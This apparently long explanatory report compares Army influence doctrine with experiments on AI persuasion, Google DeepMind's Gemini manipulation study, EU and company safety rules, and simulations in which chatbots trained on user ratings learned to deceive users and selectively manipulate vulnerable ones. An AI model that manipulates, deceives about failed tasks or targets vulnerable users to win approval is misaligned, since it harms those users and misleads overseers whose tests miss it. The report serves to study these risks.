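The studies gave their models different kinds of information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tailoring a message. Content matching addresses whatever determines whether a person will do a given thing, while contextualisation presents the same case against the person's background. Many experiments with demographic data use only contextualisation. The Army wouldn't expect much from those experiments, because its manual treats age or schooling as useful only when it strongly affects how people feel or behave. The Reddit experiment and the GPT-4 debates therefore tested a weak version of the doctrine's premise.

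The British experiments are harder to reconcile with the doctrine. Participants explained why they held an opinion, which is close to what the Army's analysts try to reconstruct in their chart of causes, but tailoring messages to those explanations added less than a point.

The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on what it is compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested correctly personalised, wrongly personalised and generic charity appeals. The wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worst, while the correctly personalised ones beat the generic appeal in only one of the two studies. Comparing only the two personalised versions would have overstated the benefit of tailoring. The results also mean that a wrong profile can be worse than no profile, which is a risk for a system that guesses people's ethnicity from their posts.

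Conversation probably explains much of the rest. A model that sends a stranger a single message may know only what is in the person's profile, but in a conversation even a model without a profile can learn from the replies. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), which tests models on simulated clients, includes a case where the client mentions being a lab technician and the model reframes its argument for someone with a scientific outlook. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds when the model can already learn about the person from the conversation. The generic replies on Reddit had a similar advantage, since each post explained what its writer believed and why.

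The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) suggested instead that tailoring is especially effective in interactive settings. But its main example was the GPT-4 debate study, which was later corrected.

| Study | What the model knew | Compared with | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological traits | Messages without tailoring | Single message | Tailored messages more persuasive |
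| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Five attributes guessed from past posts | Replies to the post alone | Forum reply | 18.0% against 16.8% earned a delta |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts from a survey | GPT-4 without the facts | Ten-minute debate | Odds up 48.7%, possibly by chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics | The same kinds of model without them | Nine-minute conversation | 0.43 points more persuasive |
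| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Demographic group | Generic and wrongly matched appeals | Single message | Beat generic in one study of two |

Some studies also measure how persuasive a message seems rather than what effect it has. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and sense of empathy in conversations about charity but did not consistently change their donations.

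A profile of the reader adds little to an AI's ability to change political opinions in conversation. An accurate profile may help more in a single message. The British experiments ended in May 2025, and newer models might make better use of the same information.

### Choosing whom to persuade

Audience analysis is also used to decide whom to approach. Experiments on tailoring can't test this because they assign people to conditions at random. The best evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions using their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

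The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but they increased signing mostly among existing supporters. Someone collecting signatures would therefore gain a lot from knowing who already agrees, even if they sent all of those people the same message. The Army's analysts make a similar judgement when they rate how susceptible an audience is to being persuaded to take one particular action.

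The study also supports the Army's insistence on measuring behaviour. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for getting signatures, a combination of all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. With only eight strategies and such similar effects on signing, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between opinions and behaviour. It also doesn't show that the two are unrelated within any one person.

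### Many facts, not all of them true

Profiles add so little that something else must make these models persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the person's moral values, which sounds much more like psychological operations, did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

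*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with elite debaters, professional canvassers and members of the public across 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

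The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. The restricted AI could still respond to what each person said, so an ability to read people can't explain much of the AI's original lead.

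In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81 percent of the models' claims accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when told to use information, and 78 percent of the time with other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model and methods, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent, or six or seven claims, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

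The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy more likely arises because a model pushed to produce more facts starts using less accurate ones. The trade-off may also be avoidable, since in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

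In the 2026 study, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The Army's 1979 manual banned lying as a propaganda technique. An army that has to speak to the same villages for years has a practical reason to follow that rule, because people will eventually check its claims. A stranger who talks to a chatbot for 14 minutes may never check what it said.

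Giving someone accurate facts to weigh is rational persuasion. But nobody can check 37 claims in about 14 minutes, a rate of more than two a minute. A system that relies on people being unable to check its claims bypasses their reasoning, even when most of the claims are true.

### How long the effects last

According to the doctrine, people who think an argument through will keep their new opinion longer. A conversation full of facts seems like a good way to get people to do that, so its effects should last.

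In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported a much weaker lasting effect for voice conversations, only 0.8 percent on hypothetical party preferences after a week. The two tests differed in medium and in what they measured, so the gap doesn't prove that the effects of text last longer than those of speech.

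Most of the effect disappears over a longer period. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their opinion experiments again after five to ten months, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The implications for the doctrine are unclear. The researchers suspected that long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections, in which case the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans'. They did not, but the human effect at follow-up was too uncertain to compare the two rates of decay with much confidence. The experiments also varied who was persuading and how quickly, but not how hard people thought. Someone might consider each of the 37 claims, or might just assume that a position with so many arguments behind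 it must be right. Both would show up as agreement straight after the conversation.

A lasting change of opinion is not always necessary. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 percent. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later, but the charity already had the money. Persuasion that gets someone to cast a vote or leak a password likewise only has to last until they act. Most of the follow-ups also measured the effect of a single conversation. Many people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

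### An audience that answers back

A military team studies a group, writes a message and then delivers it. In a conversation with a chatbot these stages overlap, because the person supplies the information while the model is already persuading them. Unlike a printed poster, a chatbot that misjudges someone can try a different argument in its next reply. An AI system may never need a file on its target, so defenders who look for one could miss the operation. The evidence would be in the transcript, for instance in questions about someone's worries followed by replies that use the answers to push for one particular act.

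Conversation also seems to persuade better than a single message. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. Some of this may come from answering people's objections, and some probably comes from length, since a seven-turn conversation has room for many more claims.

An influencer who relies on conversation needs the other person to stay and talk. Nearly all of these results come from people researchers paid to take part. The Zurich accounts avoided the problem by posting in a forum where people had asked for arguments, but people won't usually give a stranger's chatbot 14 minutes of attention. They already give that attention to a popular assistant, so accessibility is a bigger concern when the influence comes from a chatbot people use every day than when it comes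 from a fake account.

Messages also become harder to approve. A researcher in Zurich could review comments before they went out because there were fewer than 2,000 of them. Reviewing every reply in the 91,000 conversations of the 2025 experiments would have made the exchanges too slow. A reviewer could approve the model's instructions instead, but those may consist only of "be persuasive".

Pretesting becomes almost continuous. In some of the 2025 experiments, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. Such a system can keep the rejected replies, and an investigator who obtained them could compare them with the sent ones to see whether the system had passed over accurate answers in favour of more persuasive ones.

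## Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments and the rules around them

The experiments on tailored messages measured how much an AI could influence people, whether it used sound evidence, false claims or pressure. Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people, most of whom talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers counted the manipulative things the model wrote and measured the effects on participants.

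Developers and the European Union have begun to write rules on AI manipulation. Enforcing them requires a way to tell when a model has broken them, and Google DeepMind's experiments are among the few serious attempts to provide one.

### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran one experiment for each combination of three subjects and three countries, with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. All of them came from platforms that pay people to do small online tasks. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups of similar size:

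- In the manipulation group, participants talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- In the goal-only group, Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- In the card group, participants turned over cards on a screen instead of talking to an AI. The cards also favoured one side.

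Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who began neutral or on the same side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the extreme. For example, someone who supported a policy at 60 had to reach 80. In the finance experiments, the score was the share of an imaginary sum that the participant put into one of two funds.

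Each participant then had two chances to act, one of which cost money:

| Subject | Choice | Commitment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy, such as live facial recognition by police | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | A stable fund or a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen investments |
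| Health | A stronger supplement or one with fewer side effects | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The bonuses were small, at £3, $3 or ₹180 in the policy experiments and an extra £1 or $1 in finance. For India, the main text gives the extra bonus in finance as ₹180, but the participants' instructions give it as ₹60. At the end, the researchers told all participants that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

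### Results by subject

As percentages, the published counts come to:

| Outcome | Manipulation group | Goal-only group | Card group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
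| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, both versions of Gemini changed more beliefs and won more signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. On finance, both versions changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to stake their bonus, but had no reliable effect on requests for an adviser.

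Gemini did much worse on health. The manipulation group flipped their beliefs more often than the card group, but the goal-only group strengthened theirs less often than the card group. Neither version of Gemini had a detectable effect on what people did. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in health safeguards made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

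The paper's abstract reports that the model could change beliefs and behaviour, but behaviour changed reliably on only two of the six measures, signing petitions and staking a bonus. This would be a weak result by the standard of the U.S. Army, which accepts only changes in behaviour as proof of success.

Gemini strengthened a smaller share of beliefs on finance than on policy or health, although it flipped the most on finance. Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless describe finance as the subject where Gemini was most persuasive. On finance, the odds of a strengthened belief in the manipulation group were 4.76 times those in the card group, compared with 1.46 times on policy. Most of the gap between these two ratios comes from the cards, which strengthened only 17 percent of beliefs on finance, against 47 percent on policy and 58 percent on health.

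The researchers acknowledge that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, the finance cards as analysts' views and the policy cards as summaries of search results. An Army analyst would recognise this as a difference in credibility. People choosing a sleeping tablet may trust someone who has supposedly taken it more than investors trust an anonymous analyst.

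### What the actions show

Some of the actions are ambiguous evidence of influence. The researchers showed each participant a petition for whichever side that person had ended up on, and counted a signature as a success if the petition matched the model's goal. Gemini could therefore raise the number of successes by moving more people to its side, without making anyone more willing to sign. By a rough calculation, this could account for more than half of its lead over the cards.

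The finance measure has a different problem, because its published definition does not require a participant's final mix of funds to match Gemini's advice. Participants staked the bonus on that mix, so someone who resisted the advice and felt confident in their own choice could stake it too.

A participant's request for an adviser is even harder to interpret. The researchers treat it as a commitment, since the adviser would help the participant apply the choice to real life. But talking to a professional is also good protection against bad advice, and a manipulator might prefer that the person never did so. The Army's example of a man at a political rally is ambiguous in the same way, since he may have come to cheer or to protest.

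### Results by country

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12, according to the full table of tests, though the paper's text gives a slightly different count. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments and spend money, though their beliefs strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

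Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. This is sensible, but these comparisons only weakly support it because they pool all three groups, including the people who only read cards. They show that Indian participants behaved differently in these tasks, perhaps because they are more willing to sign petitions in general. To find out whether Gemini had more influence in India, the researchers would have to compare how much more effective it was than the cards in each country.

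The topics also differed by country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while British participants considered private school taxes, high-speed rail and facial recognition. Differences in results between the two countries could therefore be due to the topics.

### Counting manipulative cues

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in Gemini's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, disparaging or unfairly blaming another group ("othering and maligning"), raising doubts about the people and institutions around the participant, and raising doubts about the participant's own perception. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so an accurate warning is not a cue.

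Propensity, the share of replies that contain at least one manipulative cue, was 30.3 percent in the manipulation group and 8.8 percent in the goal-only group. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt. The 8.8 percent figure is more worrying than it looks, because nobody had asked for manipulation and conversations lasted at least five turns. If cues occurred independently across replies at that rate, more than a third of five-reply conversations would contain one, though cues probably cluster in fewer conversations.

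Having something to promote may be enough to produce cues. The researchers also had Gemini talk to simulated participants, and added a version with no side to promote, which only had to help the person decide. Cues appeared in 1.9 percent of that version's replies, compared with 22.3 percent when Gemini had a hidden goal and 64.5 percent when it had instructions to manipulate. The last two figures are more than double those from real conversations, which the researchers attribute to differences between real and simulated people. A company that tested its model only on simulated users could badly misjudge how it behaves with real ones.

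All these figures depend on another language model, which judged whether each reply contained a cue. The model was 95 percent accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a set of difficult cases. When experts reviewed a small number of these difficult cases, their agreement with the model scored 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the ordinary raters scored slightly below 0.

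With agreement that poor, the 8.8 percent figure is not reliable as an exact rate. The gap between the groups is more trustworthy, since the same judge rated both. Because the researchers validated the judge only on policy conversations, they measured propensity only there, and nobody knows how often Gemini used cues in conversations about money or health.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues count cues because they think manipulation can wrong someone even when it fails. Process harm is the harm of trying to get around a person's judgement. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. They use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is how much people change their beliefs or behaviour compared with the card group.

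Propensity and efficacy closely resemble the military's measures of performance and effectiveness. Propensity counts what the influencer did, and efficacy tracks what changed in the audience. But a military planner cares about the number of leaflets dropped only as a means to an end, and a leaflet nobody reads does almost no harm. Under the idea of process harm, trying to make someone feel guilty about a sick relative can be harmful even if it fails. Anyone who accepts this idea has a reason to count manipulative cues whether or not they work.

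Efficacy is also an imprecise measure of manipulation, because it counts people who changed their minds for good reasons along with people whom Gemini manipulated. That is why the paper's full name for it is "persuasive efficacy". It doesn't measure harm either, because the researchers chose at random which side to promote. Moving a nervous saver into the stable fund counted as much as moving one into the risky fund.

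High propensity and high efficacy together do not prove that manipulation succeeded. The model might have persuaded people with facts and also used fearmongering that had no effect.

### More cues without more influence

On policy, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often in the manipulation group as in the goal-only group, yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Most of Gemini's influence may therefore have come from ordinary argument, which would fit the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information.

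However, the study could have missed a small effect. The manipulation group flipped about 4 percentage points more often. By a rough calculation, its true rate could be anywhere from 2 points lower to nearly 10 points higher than the comparison group's.

On the other subjects, finance and health, instructions to manipulate did raise belief change. On finance, 49 percent of participants strengthened their views, compared with 42 percent without those instructions, and on health the gap in flipped beliefs was 14 points. But participants in the health experiment also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable than the goal-only version (3.3 against 2.8 out of 5) and more helpful, so the extra instructions may simply have made the chatbot more engaging. The goal-only version was also instructed not to deceive, so the groups differed in more than their manipulative cues.

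The researchers then compared how conversations ended with and without each cue. People were less likely to shift in the direction Gemini was pushing when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had disparaged another group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These results reflect the team's correction of an error in how it had filtered the data.

These results don't show that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because the researchers didn't assign the cues at random. Gemini may have used guilt because the person was already resisting. The researchers also made many of these comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, so some of the links could be due to chance. An experiment that randomised single cues would test whether fear and guilt do backfire.

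Developers cannot substitute one measurement for the other. A filter that removed every cue from Gemini's policy conversations might barely reduce its influence, because the goal-only version changed the minds of 46 percent of opponents with far fewer cues. A test of efficacy alone would have missed that the model appeals to guilt and fear when it has a side to promote.

### What the experiments cannot show

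The most serious limit is that the study compares a chatbot with cards, and the two differ in format as well as content. People can ask a chatbot questions and may pay more attention to it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped participants with the technical side of investing. If so, part of the finance result comes from education. A chatbot that tries to inform people fairly would be a better comparison, but the researchers tried this only on simulated participants. They also had no group that saw nothing, so the results measure Gemini's effect relative to one-sided cards, not its total effect.

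The experimental setting could have inflated or reduced the effects. Participants could not leave the browser window, which kept them from finding out that the campaign groups did not exist, but also from checking Gemini's claims, as a cautious investor would. But each participant used the chatbot only once and had a few pounds at stake, so a long relationship with a trusted assistant might produce larger effects. Research ethics rule out the most informative test, which would put people's real savings or health at risk.

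The experiments covered text conversations between one person and one model. The researchers did not test voice, companionship or romance, messages designed around an individual's weaknesses, or the use of AI to write material for somebody else's campaign.

Participants may also be poor judges of what happened to them. Both versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal, and participants rated whether it had given a balanced and objective view on policy. The manipulation group gave it an average of 3.5 out of 5, only slightly below the goal-only group's 3.7.

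### DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Experiments like these help determine whether a model needs extra safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind checks new frontier models against "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. At the time, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a company representative on new tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the nine experiments alongside this level when they came out in March 2026.

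The latest published version of the framework, 3.1, from April 2026, still labels the manipulation level "exploratory". A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, and if this could reasonably result in harm on a severe scale beyond what would happen without generative AI. That comparison makes the card group a more natural choice, because it represents the world without a chatbot.

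The experiments alone can't show whether a model has reached the threshold. They can show that 62 percent of people staked a small bonus instead of 52 percent, but someone must still estimate how many people a misused model would reach, how much they would lose and how often anyone would try. The Army's analysts make a similar estimate when they judge how much an act would contribute to an objective. DeepMind's framework contains no formula or number for making this estimate. The company sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each level as an early warning. If a model triggers an alert but DeepMind judges it to be far from that level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the update overall but objected that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

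DeepMind's framework classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that a hostile person exploits the model. The experiments fit the case where that person gives a chatbot a hidden goal and has it talk to the public, but not the case where a propagandist has the model draft posts. The framework's manipulation level does not cover manipulation that emerges from training with no hostile person involved. A separate level covers models that might undermine human control by getting around oversight, but its definition does not mention manipulating the people overseeing them.

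For models that reach the manipulation level, the framework recommends protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It does not recommend stronger protection because DeepMind expects this kind of harm to develop slowly and expects that society can defend itself.

### The European Union's ban and its code

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans certain practices outright. Article 5(1)(a), as Inside Privacy quotes it, covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. It applies whether a serious distortion of behaviour is "the objective, or the effect". The technique must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise make, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific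 social or economic situation, again with a test of significant harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these bans. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the guidelines divide each ban into conditions that must all be met. A chatbot that constantly pressures people but never does them significant harm would therefore be legal under Article 5. Akbulut and colleagues chose a broader definition partly because they wanted to catch manipulative behaviour before a model's release, when no harm has happened yet.

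The words "or the effect" are important for AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. That reading is in tension with the word "purposefully", but under it a company could break the law with a chatbot that learned to manipulate in training. DeepMind's threshold has no equivalent provision for unintended manipulation.

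DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the banned practices. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a European army could run an AI-assisted psychological operation that Article 5 would forbid a company to run.

In 2025 the EU published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that developers should assess, and its definition covers influence on large populations and on people who make high-stakes decisions. Its concern with what a model might enable across a society differs from that of Article 5 of the Act, which protects individual users from particular systems.

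### OpenAI's decision to move persuasion elsewhere

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. The company would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

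Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought the company might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi found the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

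The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of GPT-4o's effect on opinions had faded after a month, which suggests that much of the harm would not be permanent. But an election result or an emptied savings account outlasts the opinion that led to it. The nine experiments show that persuasion is measurable to some extent, but inferring severe harm from results involving small bonuses is still guesswork.

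Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's rules through a second framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements, including the EU Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes it among its capability thresholds. OpenAI defines tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before release, particularly against influence operations.

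OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations, because no laboratory test reproduces a network of fake accounts and the company can see what its own customers are doing. Monitoring is less convincing against a chatbot that manipulates its own users. Those users may never complain, since people in DeepMind's manipulation group thought the chatbot was fairly balanced. An automated monitor would also have to recognise manipulative cues in millions of conversations, and DeepMind's judge struggled with the difficult ones.

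OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change again. In August, Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported that the company was rewriting it for cybersecurity reasons. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version in its assessment of a new model.

### Targets, vulnerabilities and effects

These rules use some of the doctrine's vocabulary, but with different meanings:

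| | Target | Vulnerability | Effect that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army doctrine | A foreign group or individual selected for one objective | Any characteristic, motive or condition that can help to influence them | A specific, countable act |
| DeepMind's threshold | People who interact with the model in high-stakes contexts | Not defined | Changed beliefs and behaviour that add severe harm |
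| Article 5 | Any person or group | Age, disability, or social or economic situation | Distorted behaviour, with significant harm done or likely |
| OpenAI's 2026 framework | Mainly the public and democratic processes | Not defined | Distorted behaviour, for example through election interference |

The largest difference is in what counts as a vulnerability. In the Army's example of adolescents who collect explosives, a boy's wish to keep his younger brother safe is a vulnerability because it bears on the act the Army wants. Article 5(1)(b) would not count that wish, though it would count his age and poverty. The legal list protects people who are easy to exploit in general. It would not cover a system that finds and exploits the one thing a healthy, prosperous adult cares about, unless the technique was manipulative enough to fall under the first ban.

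The doctrine also covers a narrower range of effects, while DeepMind and the EU have to worry about any change that does enough harm, even if nobody planned it.

Several steps of the doctrine have no counterpart in these rules. For example, none of the rules calls for testing how well a model can choose its targets. Neither DeepMind's experiments nor those on tailored messages could measure this. When the topic was health, Gemini barely changed how many people paid for a supplement, but a system that could approach only the most anxious insomniacs might have done much better.

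The experiments also lacked pretesting. Gemini had only a prompt and the conversation to work from, with no trial results showing which arguments had worked on similar people. DeepMind's framework calls for testing models with the extra tools a misuser might add, which could include such results, but it doesn't mention them.

The rules also don't call for a test of psychological actions. DeepMind's judge checks what the model writes, so it can catch a false claim that an offer ends at midnight. But an AI agent with access to a booking system could create real urgency by cancelling the later appointments, and everything it wrote about that urgency would be true.

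## Chatbots trained on user approval

In Google DeepMind's experiments, researchers instructed Gemini to promote one side. A chatbot can also learn to manipulate people without such instructions if its developer trains it to win users' approval. In simulations, chatbots trained this way have learned to manipulate a small group of vulnerable users while treating everyone else properly. This resembles the Army's selection of a target audience, although no person selected these users.

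### Learning from users' ratings

Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot's responses are scored and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Traditionally, the scores are based on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Developers are increasingly interested in users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which are free and plentiful and come from the people the product is meant to serve.

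Users may approve of a response because it flatters them, or because they have not yet found out that it is wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users rate the responses, their conversations can reveal a lot about them, so training can reward using different tricks on different people.

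### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues were probably the first to show this happening with a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its responses. In each round, they trained the chatbot to produce more responses like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down. They repeated this until its approval stopped rising.

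The chatbot worked in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they could not see. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, to talk them out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
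- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The original model mostly behaved well, although it already agreed too readily about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including the largest, also behaved worse after the same kind of training.

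A false booking confirmation is simple deception, but leaving out the risks of smoking is closer to manipulation, since everything the chatbot writes can be true.

These results depend on how the simulated users behaved. In the advice setting, users who tried the harmful thing always had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. Every user in this part of the study could also be won over by harmful responses. Real therapy patients vary, and many would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement.

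### When only 2 percent of users are vulnerable

The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of patient. Vulnerable patients, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of patients were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those patients while giving the others appropriate advice.

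The researchers also gave the trained chatbot two patients who differed only in their character traits, and it responded harmfully to the vulnerable one. Targeting still emerged when the descriptions of vulnerable patients did not call them gullible. It required only some sign that distinguished the patients who would reward encouragement.

An example shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are vulnerable. Each user approves of an honest response with probability 0.5. Manipulation raises this to 0.9 for vulnerable users but lowers it to 0.3 for the other 980, who notice and dislike it.

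| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval among 20 vulnerable users | Approval among 980 others | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.508 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.312 |

Manipulating every user sharply lowers average approval, but manipulating only the vulnerable ones raises it by 0.008 (20 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000). Training that rewards approval will therefore favour the chatbot that manipulates selectively.

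The chatbot does not need to identify vulnerable users with certainty. Manipulation gains 0.4 in approval if the user is vulnerable and loses 0.2 otherwise, so it raises expected approval whenever the chance that the user is vulnerable is above one in three. That threshold is the same whether vulnerable users make up 2 percent of the total or 0.2 percent. But a rarer group gives the chatbot fewer examples to learn from, so in practice it might not learn to manipulate a very small one. Real people may also reveal their vulnerability less clearly than the simulated patients, whose descriptions the chatbot could read.

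An average would be a poor way to catch the selective chatbot. If a company tried the honest and selective versions on 1,000 users each, chance variation would easily hide a difference of 0.008. With 100,000 users each, the company would probably detect the difference, but it would look like an improvement and make the company more confident in releasing the wrong version.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

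Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

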